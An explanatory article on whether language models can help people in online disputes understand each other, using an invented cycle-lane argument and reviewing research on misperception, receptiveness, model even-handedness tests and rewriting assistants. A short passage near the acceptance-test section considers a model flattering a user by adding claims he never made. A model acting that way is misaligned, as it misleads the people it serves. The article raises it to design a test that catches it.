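# Can language models help two people in a heated online argument understand each other?

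## How online arguments go wrong, and what it means to understand an opponent

People arguing online often reply to a more extreme, foolish or hostile view than the one the other person holds, a mistake called an *uncharitable misreading*. Since the early 2020s, researchers have been testing whether large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, can help. Some of the resulting tools suggest kinder wording before a message is sent. Others mediate, draft statements that both sides might sign, or choose which posts people see. Their designers borrow a lot from older psychology research on why people misjudge opponents and what good listeners do.

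In an invented example, a town council plans a cycle lane on Station Road, and two residents comment on the local paper's story about it. Colin, who runs a hardware shop there, writes, "Take out the parking and the shops are finished. Half my customers drive and some of them can't walk far. Nobody asked us." Ruth replies, "So your parking matters more than a child's life. A van clipped my daughter on that road in March. We need a kerb between the bikes and the traffic." Colin tells her that people like her won't stop until every car is off the road.

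| | What the writer claimed | What the other person heard | A fair restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin | The shops will lose customers, some of whom can't walk far, and the council never consulted the traders | Parking matters more than children's safety | "You expect to lose customers who can't easily reach you without a car, and you're angry that nobody asked you." |
| Ruth | A van hit her daughter, so the road needs a kerb between bicycles and traffic | Every car should go | "You want something solid between the bikes and the traffic, because a van has already hit your daughter there." |

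A *restatement* puts another person's view in one's own words, and it is fair if that person accepts it as theirs. So Colin decides whether Ruth has restated his view fairly, and she can do that without agreeing with any of it. The two may well remain opposed once they understand each other, since the street may be too narrow for both a kerb and the parking, but they would then be arguing about the width of the street, which they do disagree about.

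### Why people misread each other online

Online arguments go wrong partly because text has no tone of voice, and writers forget this. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005) reports five experiments in which people tended to overestimate how well they could communicate by e-mail. The last two experiments traced this overconfidence to the difficulty of getting outside one's own perspective. Writers "hear" a sentence in the tone they intend, while readers get only the words. Colin may have typed "Nobody asked us" wearily, but Ruth could just as easily read it as a sneer.

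Readers also tend to overestimate how angry writers are. Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023) describes how the psychologist William Brady and his colleagues tested this on Twitter. They used machine learning to find people who were tweeting about American politics with high or low levels of outrage, and asked them within 15 minutes of posting how outraged and how happy they had felt. Then they asked 650 other people to judge those feelings from the tweets. The observers saw more outrage than the writers reported, though they judged happiness more accurately. The design can't fully exclude the possibility that writers played down their anger when a researcher asked about it.

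In follow-up studies, Brady's team built artificial newsfeeds. People who saw the angrier feed drew on a few especially furious tweets to conclude that Twitter users in general were angrier, and they rated new outraged posts as more appropriate for the platform. The angrier feed also raised *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Carriere (2026) checked the results independently in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"* and found a data-processing error that had duplicated observations in the first three studies. After correcting it, Carriere still reproduced all the reported effects.

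Ruth's reply to Colin is also a performance for everyone else reading the thread, and audiences reward some performances more than others. Tweets with moral and emotional language are more likely to be shared than neutral ones, according to research reviewed in *Morality in the anthropocene*. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) analyzed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users and ran two experiments with 240 people. They found that users learn from positive feedback to express more outrage over time. Popular Science's *Social media really is making us more morally outraged* reports that mostly political moderates learned this.

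Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, analysed 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions over three years and found that commenters who were not anonymous were more aggressive than those who were. This is fairly good evidence against the popular view that anonymity is to blame for online aggression. They explain that people who believe they are defending social norms have little reason to hide their identity. But petition comments mostly come from a crowd attacking a public target, so the finding may not apply to two neighbours arguing about a road.

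People also enter arguments overestimating how much the other side hates them. Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,056 people and followed a second sample of 2,707 over time. They asked Democrats and Republicans how they saw each other and how they thought the other party saw them. In both parties, at least 70% overestimated how much the other side disliked and dehumanized their own. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Democrats and Republicans Dislike Each Other Far Less Than Most Believe*, senior author Emile Bruneau said the imagined hostility was more than twice the real amount. People who overestimated more were also more willing to avoid the other party and to support undemocratic tactics against it. This correlation doesn't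 show that overestimating causes hostility, since hostile people may assume that others are hostile too.

The bias also occurs outside party politics. Lees and Cikara found it in competitive situations but not in cooperative ones, across seven experiments and a survey with 4,282 people in total. A comment thread about a local plan is highly competitive when one side will win and the other will lose.

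People also misjudge what their opponents think. In *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy*, Democrats and Republicans rated the importance of things like fraud-free elections at around 90 on a 100-point scale, and the parties differed by less than two points. Yet Democrats expected their own side to score 32 points higher than Republicans in one study and 39 points higher in another. *Illusory interparty disagreement* found that Democrats underestimated how often Republicans would remove hateful posts aimed at Black people, Jews or Palestinians. In *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil*, each party rated the other as more unintelligent than immoral.

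Nearly all of this evidence comes from American party politics, where the groups are large and the labels are old. None of these studies measured what shopkeepers believe about cyclists. Colin is probably drawing on a similar caricature when he writes "people like her" in his last comment, but we don't know how large his error would be. A conversation could correct it, but people tend to avoid such conversations. Wald and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misplaced Divides?* that this is partly because people expect them to go worse than they would.

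### Four outcomes that studies run together

After a helper joins the Station Road thread, things could improve in at least four ways, each of which can happen without the others.

*Accurate understanding* means being able to restate the other person's view fairly. Ruth could gain it in private, by rereading Colin's comment over breakfast and noticing his point about customers who can't walk far. If she posts nothing, he feels as ignored as before, and she may like him no better and still want the kerb. The most direct test would be to have Ruth write down Colin's view and ask him whether she has it right. An easier test, which Moore-Berg and her colleagues used for feelings between political parties, compares people's guesses about the other side with that side's own answers.

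Another test is the *ideological Turing test*, which a person passes by stating an opposing view so well that its holders take them for one of their own. The name comes from Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. The libertarian economist Bryan Caplan proposed the political version, and LessWrong's *Ideological Turing Tests* quotes his proposal. Caplan would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the fake. The liberal economist Paul Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The ideological turing test*, turned the idea into a measure, using 1,200 participants, 200 from each side of three British controversies. They like that it records what people can do, whereas most measures of open-mindedness rely on what people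 say about themselves. Others use the exercise to try to reduce people's animosity by having them argue the opposite side.

In Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, a study of 1,648 people, Democrats and Republicans wrote 100-word statements explaining why they belonged to one party or the other, some sincerely and some pretending. Both sides imitated the other convincingly. Yet in surveys, the same two parties misjudge each other badly. The two methods probably measure different knowledge. A partisan can know the other side's standard arguments and still be wrong about how many people on that side believe them, or how much they hate anyone. A 100-word statement also leaves little room for anything beyond those arguments. And the test measures how well people can imitate a typical member of a group, while Ruth needs to understand one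 man. She might pass as a typical shopkeeper and still have no idea what Colin is worried about.

*Feeling understood* is a person's own report that the other side heard and grasped their view, whether or not it did. Ruth could make Colin feel understood by telling him "I completely hear you, small shops are the heart of this town", even if she had taken in nothing about his customers. Researchers measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I felt heard by the other person". *Why Do You Feel That Way?* (Shaughnessy, Hutchens and colleagues, 2025) uses that statement and seven others, on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

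Warmth is how kindly people feel towards an opponent or the opponent's group. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Subtracting a person's rating of the other side from their rating of their own side measures affective polarization. If Colin discovers that Ruth's daughter plays football with his grandson, he may rate Ruth much higher while still believing that she wants to abolish the car.

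Agreement is the easiest to measure. People usually rate a statement such as "The council should build the Station Road cycle lane" on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", before and after the discussion. Colin might move up that scale because he reads that takings rose on a similar street elsewhere. He would then agree with a woman he neither likes nor understands. Agreement can also rise because one person gives in, so on its own it is weak evidence that either person understands the other.

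### What good listeners do, and what it achieves

Designers now build old techniques into language models: restating the other person's point, acknowledging it, hedging one's own claims and asking questions. Without conceding anything about her daughter's safety, Ruth might have written, "I understand that some of your customers can't manage without a car. I think the road needs a kerb, but perhaps there's a way to keep a few bays. Which ones matter most to you?"

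Psychologists use the term *conversational receptiveness* for language that shows thoughtful engagement with an opposing view. In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) found that Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. They also wrote a "receptiveness recipe" for others to follow. A recipe seems necessary because, according to slides from Harvard Kennedy School, people who are merely told to sound receptive use the wrong cues, politeness and formality.

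*Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* has the most detailed evidence on which cues make a message seem receptive. The researchers took messages by 2,860 writers on police conduct or campus sexual assault and had 5,454 people who disagreed with the writers rate how receptive each message was. A statistical model then estimated how much each of ten features of the wording predicted the ratings. Expressions of agreement had the largest positive weight (0.263), closely followed by acknowledgement such as "I understand that" (0.255). Hedges such as "perhaps" had a small positive weight (0.037). Negations such as "can't" had the largest negative weight (−0.071), followed by words like "just" and "only" (−0.053). Given two messages, the model picked the one that a given rater found more receptive 60.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. The raters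 agreed with each other only 60.6% of the time, so people also find it hard to judge receptiveness from a single short message.

The same researchers then recruited 729 American liberals and conservatives to answer a political opponent's statement, to test whether the wording changes anything. About half first learned four markers of receptiveness, with sample phrases, and had a chance to win a $50 bonus for the most receptive messages. Another 2,328 people from the opposing side, who didn't know about the training, read the answers, replied and rated the writers.

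| Outcome | Trained writers | Untrained writers |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents' rating of the writer (1 to 5) | 3.07 | 2.52 |
| Opponents' rating of others with the writer's politics (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.17 |

The ratings average how trustworthy, reasonable and likeable the writer seemed and how willing the reader was to interact with them again. Half a point on a five-point scale is a lot for a few minutes' instruction. The benefit to the writer's whole side was about a fifth as large. In a replication with 1,787 people, that smaller benefit was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.086), but it was when the researchers pooled the two samples. The replies also became more receptive, by about a seventh as much as the training had changed the writers' own language, so the softer wording did not generally invite more aggressive replies. In an earlier study of 119 pairs of government executives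 who disagreed, the less receptive partner likewise moved towards the more receptive one, rather than the reverse.

All the attitudes on that list belong under warmth. The experiments did not test whether readers could state the writer's position any better, or whether readers changed their own position. The trained writers' greater use of agreeing phrases statistically accounted for 27% of the improvement in how opponents rated them, more than any other feature. The researchers suggest that finding something to agree on may be a good way to correct an opponent's exaggerated idea of the dispute, but agreement may also just be pleasant to read. The training consisted of phrases, so the effect evidently doesn't require much curiosity about the other person. That is encouraging for having a machine supply the phrases, as a later experiment with people chatting about gun policy did, but slightly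 worrying if the aim is understanding.

Simply asking questions can make the other person seem more heard. Shaughnessy's team filmed two-minute political conversations in which a woman with firm views either did or did not ask her quieter companion things like "What do you think?" Viewers answered the feeling-heard items as though they were the companion. With the questions, the average rose from 2.59 to 3.29 on the 0-to-6 scale when the subject was homelessness (507 viewers), and from 2.37 to 2.89 when it was abortion (498 viewers). The effect did not depend on whether viewers shared the questioner's politics. The questions also made viewers more eager to discuss politics themselves after the homelessness video, but not after the abortion video. The viewers were only imagining how the companion felt, which is much easier than being in the conversation themselves.

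*Listen for a change?* reports a field experiment in which trained canvassers spoke by video for about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorized immigration. The researchers separately randomized whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser practised attentive, nonjudgmental listening. The story reduced prejudice and shifted policy views, and the change was still present five weeks later. The listening made people think better of the canvasser but did not add to the persuasion. Good listening can evidently earn warmth without bringing agreement closer. *Listening across the divide* (Saluk, Itzchakov and colleagues, 2026) found that it also improved speakers' well-being during a disagreement.

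Feeling understood is harder to separate from agreement. Ren and Schaumberg (2024), in *Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening*, ran 11 studies with 3,396 adults in which they held the listener's behaviour constant, or controlled it, and varied only whether the listener later turned out to agree. Speakers consistently rated listeners who disagreed as worse listeners. The Psychologist describes one exception, in which listeners who showed respect and interest and explained in general terms why they disagreed did get credit for listening well, but the speakers had taken this to mean that the listeners partly agreed with them. If this holds for Colin, Ruth could restate his worry perfectly, add that she still wants the kerb, and he would think she hadn't listened well. A tool that made her sound closer to agreeing than she is would get a better score from him on "I felt heard" but leave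 him with a less accurate idea of what she thinks.

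## Testing whether models state each side fairly

To help Ruth and Colin, a language model must be able to restate each one's view in words that person would accept. If a rewriting assistant misunderstands Ruth, it will write a message she never meant to send. A mediator that misstates Colin's view will give Ruth the same misreading she started with, and she may believe it more readily because it comes from a neutral party. AI companies mostly test whether a model helps both political sides equally well, which is easier, and a model could pass such a test while misdescribing both sides.

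### Equal help for opposite sides

Anthropic wants its Claude models to pass the ideological Turing test by describing each side's views in ways that side "would recognize and support". Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes this aim and the company's test for bias, which uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mainly from American politics. The prompts in each pair ask for the same kind of help, such as a persuasive essay, a review of the evidence or a funny story, but from opposite sides of an issue.

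Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then grades the answers. According to *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, Anthropic's technical notes on the test, the grader reads the two answers together and judges whether the first is better, the second is better or they are similarly helpful. It compares arguments by their evidence and persuasiveness, stories by their originality and execution, and explanations by their thoroughness, clarity and accuracy. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half. So a score of 95% means that the grader rated the two answers similarly helpful in 95% of pairs, but it doesn't show that people on either side would recognize their own views in the answers.

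The grader also scores each answer for refusal and for "opposing perspectives", meaning how much it hedges or brings up counterarguments. The opposing perspectives score runs from 1 (a confident, one-sided case) to 5 (an answer so hedged that its position is hard to find). Only answers that score 4 or 5 count as acknowledging the other side.

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses |
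|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | under 31% | under 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | under 31% | under 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic first reported that Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views 28% of the time, then corrected the figure to 35% eleven days later. The top four models' scores for even-handedness are too close to rank them. The comparison also slightly favored Claude, because Anthropic tested its own models with their usual system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before every conversation), which told Claude to be even-handed. GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt, but Gemini still scored highest.

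Claude models released in 2026 do about as well or slightly better. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports even-handedness scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement in even-handedness came from requests for funny stories with a political point and for attempts to persuade the user. Scores this high leave the test little room to distinguish between good models.

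Hedging is not a virtue when a model restates somebody's view. Suppose a model tells Colin, "You expect the shops to lose customers, although evidence from other streets is mixed." The second half may be true, but Colin didn't say it, and he would be right to reject the sentence.

### Who does the grading

Anthropic checked its grader by having other models grade a sample of the same answers. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Most pairs in the sample were even-handed, so two graders who usually answer "similarly helpful" will often agree even if they can't judge the difference well. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 when graders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.55 for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, which implies that they would have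 agreed on about 82% of pairs by chance.

The graders disagreed mostly about Llama 4. According to an appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them was only a statement that the issue was complex and people disagreed about it. Claude gave such pairs lower marks. Claude was surely right, since readers learn nothing about either side's views from an answer like that, but Llama's low score therefore depends partly on which model does the grading.

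A more basic problem is that nobody who holds the views reads the answers. Suppose a model writes that shopkeepers oppose cycle lanes to protect their profits and that parents support them because they hate cars. If it argued both cases with equally good prose and statistics, the grader might well call the answers similarly helpful, but Colin and Ruth would both object. Comparing paired answers detects favouritism quite well, but it hardly ever detects a model that caricatures both sides. For OpenAI's own test, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* lists five kinds of bias. One of them, "asymmetric coverage", also concerns balance. It means emphasizing one perspective where several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer.

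Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had people judge the models' answers. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Participants compared answers in pairs without knowing which models had written them, and both Democrats and Republicans thought that nearly all the models leaned left. Stanford GSB reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw a left-wing slant in nearly every model's answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) adds that Google's Gemini models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Google's models also ranked ahead of OpenAI's in Anthropic's test six months later.

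Raters agreed across party lines, so these ratings are hard to dismiss as Republican bias. But they measure only how answers look, and the researchers warn that an accurate answer can look slanted when the facts favour one side. The ratings also don't show whether slanted answers change people's minds. Restating Colin's view largely avoids the problem of accurate answers looking slanted, because he is the best authority on what he thinks, whatever the facts about parking are.

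Westwood and his colleagues also told the models to be neutral. The answers became more ambivalent, people saw less slant in them, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. That is useful for a chatbot answering questions about abortion, but an ambivalent description would misrepresent Ruth and Colin, since neither of them is ambivalent.

The user's wording also affects what a model writes. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared ten models' answers to political questions that differed only in contested terms, the loaded words that one side prefers and the other avoids. Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for the open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed models. Building one side's assumptions into the question had a larger average effect (1.14 points on a five-point scale) than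 changing the terms (0.74 points).

These figures concern the models' own stated opinions, so they don't show that their restatements of other people's views shift as well. Still, if Ruth pastes the thread into a chatbot and asks why a shopkeeper would put "free car storage" ahead of children, it may describe Colin's position differently than if he had asked about "customer parking". As a precaution, a tool that serves both people would do better to give the model their original comments and a request that neither of them wrote.

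### Comparing a summary with one's own opinion

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers came closer to asking the people concerned. They built *DeliberationBank*, a collection of opinions and ratings. Americans wrote 3,000 opinions on ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, with a separate group of 300 people for each question. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of subsets of these opinions. Then 4,500 new people, six for each summary, each wrote an opinion on the question before rating the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it would be for making policy. They also compared it with a second summary.

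These raters had not written any of the opinions in the summary. A man who thinks tariffs will ruin his farm might give a summary a low mark because the model left out views like his, or because nobody in that batch of opinions had mentioned farming. The ratings therefore measure whether a summary of other people's views also covers the rater's own. That matters a great deal for public consultations, but it is only indirect evidence about whether models restate people's views accurately.

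The study's results on using models as graders are probably more important. The researchers gave several models the same marking task as the raters, along with each rater's written opinion and the summary. No correlation between the models' marks and the people's exceeded 0.4, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together exactly. For representativeness, the better correlations were around 0.30 to 0.35. Some of this disagreement must be noise, since only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary, and people use five-point scales differently. Even so, it is a much weaker result than the 92% agreement between Claude and GPT-5. Models evidently agree with one another about fairness more than they agree with the people whose views are supposed to be represented.

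To get a better grader, the researchers trained a small model on 3,600 of the human judgments. Averaged over the four qualities, its scores correlated with people's at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next best model. They also checked whether it ranked the five summarizing models in the same order as people did. The rank correlation on representativeness was 0.60, which could easily arise by chance with only five models.

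The small model then marked summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. The average marks ranged from 0.550 for the smallest model to 0.622 for GPT-5-Mini. On the original five-point scale, that is about 3.4 to 4.0, so most models were decent and few stood out. Marks improved as the models were given more opinions to summarize, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI is changing people's lives, and asked the writers whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. This time the models used these opinions to write the summaries. Every model represented writers who said they were in the minority less well than the others. The gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI, or roughly 0.6 and 0.2 points on the five-point scale. The trained grader gave these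 scores, so they don't show whether the writers themselves felt left out.

The researchers also used a program to find minority opinions, meaning those whose content was unusual compared with others on the same side or topic. These fared worse too, by 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI, whereas randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. The people who held these opinions hardly overlapped with those who believed they were in a minority. People who believed they were in a minority often held quite common views but expressed them hesitantly ("I'm not sure if the tariff policy will have a positive or negative impact"). Many people with unusual reasons, such as one who favoured tariffs because they restart conversations about race, didn't know their reasons were unusual.

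Nobody can outnumber Colin in a conversation between two people, but a model could still leave out his unusual reasons. Shopkeepers often complain about trade and less often mention customers who can't walk far. A model that has read thousands of arguments about cycle lanes may keep Colin's point about trade and drop the one about those customers, even though Ruth might have sympathized with it.

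Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tried to stop models from smoothing over disagreement between film reviews by having a fixed mathematical procedure, rather than a model, weigh the opinions. A model first reduces each review to a list of judgments, such as "plot: good" and "pacing: bad". The procedure then finds the set of judgments with the smallest total distance from all the reviewers' lists, averaging when there is a tie, and a model puts the result into prose. Strong models such as GPT-5 could produce reasonable summaries without the procedure, but weaker ones often couldn't, and the procedure made their results much more consistent.

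The method works better for a crowd than for two people. If Colin rates the cycle lane "bad" and Ruth rates it "good", neither rating is closer to their combined view, so the procedure averages them into "mixed", which neither of them thinks. Systems that draft one statement for a whole group, such as the Habermas Machine, must decide how much weight to give a minority, but a helper in a two-person argument can restate each person's view separately.

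### Caricatures of political groups

People imagine their opponents to be more extreme than they are, as the previous section described. Models learn from what people write, so we might expect them to do the same, and the older ones exaggerated more than people did. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used ten questions from a long-running American election survey, most of them with seven-point answer scales. On health insurance, for example, 1 meant a government plan for everyone and 7 meant leaving it to individuals and private insurers. Democrats and Republicans had given their own positions, and survey respondents had also estimated each party's position. The researchers asked six models to estimate the parties' positions too.

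They measured exaggeration with a number called gamma (γ):

*predicted Republican position = (1 + γ) × actual Republican average − γ × actual Democratic average*

A gamma of 0 means the prediction is right, and a positive gamma means it places Republicans too far from Democrats, by gamma times the real distance between them. Suppose Republicans average 5 and Democrats average 4. The survey respondents' gamma was 0.44, so they would place Republicans at 5.44. GPT-4, with 0.89, would place them at 5.89, and Google's Gemini-Pro, with 1.66, at 6.66. All six models had a higher average gamma than the human respondents, though the figures varied widely between questions.

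Part of the apparent exaggeration could be accurate, because survey respondents placed *themselves* on the scale, while the predictions were about the *party*, and a party's politicians may be more extreme than its voters. It is safer to compare the models' predictions with the answers of people who were asked the same question about the parties, and the models' predictions are still more extreme.

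The researchers tried three prompts based on remedies that psychologists have found useful for people. The first explained the mistake of judging a group by the traits that set it apart, the second asked the model to give reasons, and the third showed the model its first answer and invited a revision. They scored stereotyping by how strongly a model tied a party to its most distinctive answer, relative to how common that answer was among the party's supporters. The prompts helped most when the initial score was high. On the election survey, GPT-4's score fell from 115 to between 25 and 33, depending on the prompt. The prompts did little for Qwen2.5, which started at 11, and explaining the mistake to the small Llama 3 model worsened its score from 11 to 17.

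Most of those models are now several generations old, but researchers have also found stereotyping in newer ones. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) tested whether five models could predict how people's opinions change. It drew on America in One Room, a 2019 event where 526 voters received balanced briefing papers, deliberated, and took the same survey before and after. Wali and Tayyab gave the models the participants' demographic details, had them answer as those people, and showed them the briefings. Five of the survey questions were about members of the opposing party, with answers on a scale from 0 to 10.

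| | Change in hostility towards the other party |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

GPT-5.1's simulated voters in both parties became more hostile after reading balanced information, while real voters became slightly less hostile. Three of the other models exaggerated the improvement at least fivefold. Wali and Tayyab attribute the errors to the models stereotyping the people they simulate. That is plausible for GPT-5.1, but other factors also contributed. When the researchers replaced the briefings with articles on pasta, gardening and chess, the simulated voters in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini became friendlier towards the other party by 0.75 points. Few real partisans would change that much after reading unrelated articles. The real participants had also deliberated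 together, which the models did not do in the main test.

More detail about the individual seems to help. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) gave models long life stories, often of more than 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while other methods describe the person much more briefly. With these backstories, the models' answers as Democrats and Republicans came closer to those of real partisans than with any other method the researchers compared. A helper on Station Road won't have Colin's life story, but it will have his comments and can ask him a question. Either is likely to be a better guide than "local shopkeeper, opposes cycle lane".

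### An acceptance test for two people

None of these studies asked both people in an argument whether a model had described their views correctly. This would be simple to test. The model reads the thread and writes a short restatement of each person's view, which that person accepts or corrects. Neither sees the other's restatement, so irritation at a generous account of the opponent doesn't affect their answer. The researchers count a restatement as fair only if the person accepts the first version unchanged, because almost anyone will agree to something after enough revisions. Then they compare how often the two sides accept.

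Suppose they collect 200 arguments about cycle lanes, each between a supporter and an opponent, with these invented results:

| | Opponent accepts | Opponent corrects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter accepts | 128 | 44 | 172 |
| Supporter corrects | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Total | 144 | 56 | 200 |

Supporters accept 86% of the restatements and opponents 72%. The average, 79%, would hide that gap of 14 percentage points. The 95% margin of error on the gap is about 7 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20 arguments, the margin would be about 23 points, and the same gap could plausibly be due to chance.

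A mediator also needs to restate both sides correctly, which happens in only 128 of the 200 arguments (64%). In the other 36%, it would begin by misdescribing at least one of the people it was trying to help. The corrections would show developers what to fix. For example, 30 of the 56 dissatisfied opponents might write that the model mentioned lost trade but left out customers with bad knees.

Opponents of cycle lanes might still accept fewer restatements because they are harder to please or more suspicious of machines, rather than because the model is unfair to them. To find out, the researchers could have careful people restate the same arguments, then hide which restatements came from people and which from the model. If supporters accepted 85% of the human versions and opponents 73%, most of the gap would have nothing to do with the model.

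A model could also get a high acceptance rate by writing vague restatements. Colin and Ruth would both accept "You care about the future of Station Road." One safeguard is to show some people a restatement written for somebody else on their side. If people accept 70% of those and 72% of the ones written for them, the 72% is little evidence that the model captured each person's own view.

Flattery is harder to catch, because Colin will happily accept a restatement that improves his argument. If the model adds a survey of disabled shoppers that he has never heard of, he may decide it was part of his point all along. Somebody with no stake in the road would have to check each claim in the restatement against what he wrote.

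## An assistant that suggests kinder wording before a message is sent

A model that can restate Colin's view fairly could also help Ruth word her reply to him. When she tries to send it, a *rewriting assistant* first offers a few gentler versions, and she sends whichever she likes. Colin sees only the message she sends. Argyle, Bail and colleagues ran the founding test of this idea in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, by having 1,574 Americans chat about gun laws. They describe the results in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023).

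### The gun-policy experiment

The researchers paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who thought the laws were about right or too strict, and the partners chatted anonymously by text. In about two thirds of the pairs, one partner had an assistant built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model far weaker than today's. The assistant held back that person's first message of more than four words, and their message at every other turn after that. Each time, it showed three rewordings, whether or not the draft was rude. The writer could send a rewording, edit it, or send the original.

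Each rewording used a different technique from research on listening. One restated the other person's point, one validated it ("I can see you care a lot about this issue"), and one was simply more polite. On Station Road, the assistant might leave Ruth's sentences about the van and the kerb alone and replace only her opening:

| Version | Ruth's opening sentence |
|---|---|
| Her own draft | "So your parking matters more than a child's life." |
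| Restating | "You expect to lose customers who drive, and some of them can't walk far." |
| Validating | "I can see how much those shops mean to you." |
| Polite | "Please could you think about the children who use that road, too?" |

Users accepted about two thirds of the suggestions. The researchers reported 1,798 acceptances out of 2,742, but they also counted only 899 drafts replaced by a rewording, exactly half of 1,798. About 520 people had the assistant, and each chat was due to end after four prompts, so there should have been at most about 2,080 prompts, fewer than the 2,742 reported. Both published numbers may be double the true counts, which would leave the share unchanged. Of the accepted rewordings, 40% were the polite kind, which requires no knowledge of what the other person thinks. Restatements and validations made up 30% each.

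The rewordings people chose had more acknowledgement, agreement, hedging and positive emotion than their drafts. They covered the same topics in the same proportions, which the researchers took as evidence that the assistant changed the tone and not the content. But comparing topics can't detect a change in what someone claims about a topic. For example, rewording Colin's "The shops are finished" as "I worry that the shops may suffer" would weaken his claim but keep the topic the same.

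After the chat, everyone answered five questions about its quality, including whether they felt "heard and understood" by their partner. Four more questions measured *democratic reciprocity*, the researchers' term for a willingness to respect people who disagree about guns and let them make their case. The table below compares results with those of people whose chats had no assistant. A point is one hundredth of the full scale.

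| Outcome | Partner of the person with the assistant | Person with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the conversation | up about 4 points | no clear change |
| Willingness to respect opponents | up about 2.5 points, or about 6 with the full dose | up by a similar amount |
| Views on gun policy | no added change | no added change |

The gains are modest, though about as large as those from similar programmes that rely on human moderators. They seemed largest in pairs who disagreed most at the start, but the evidence for that is weaker. When the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no remaining effect. One short chat with a stranger could hardly be expected to have a lasting effect, and nobody knows whether months of using an assistant would.

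### People who left early

The "full dose" was four sets of suggestions, and only 698 people (44%) were in chats long enough for it. The researchers randomized who got an assistant, but they couldn't randomize how long people kept talking. To estimate the effect of a full dose, they compared long chats with an assistant to equally long chats without one. This comparison is fair as long as the assistant didn't influence who stayed, and they checked and found no sign that it did.

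Even so, the 6-point gain comes from people who kept talking to an opponent until the end of the conversation. Colin gave up on Ruth after one reply, so he might never receive a second reworded message.

An early version of the paper, *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023), gives more cautious estimates. It measured "divisiveness" with an index that combined a feeling thermometer with people's reports of how well they could understand and respect the other side. Among all the partners, including those whose chats ended before any suggestion appeared, the assistant significantly improved the quality of the conversation but did not significantly reduce divisiveness. When the effect was scaled up to account for people who left early, the reduction was significant only with three or more suggestions. The evidence that partners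 felt better understood is therefore stronger than the evidence that they thought better of their opponents.

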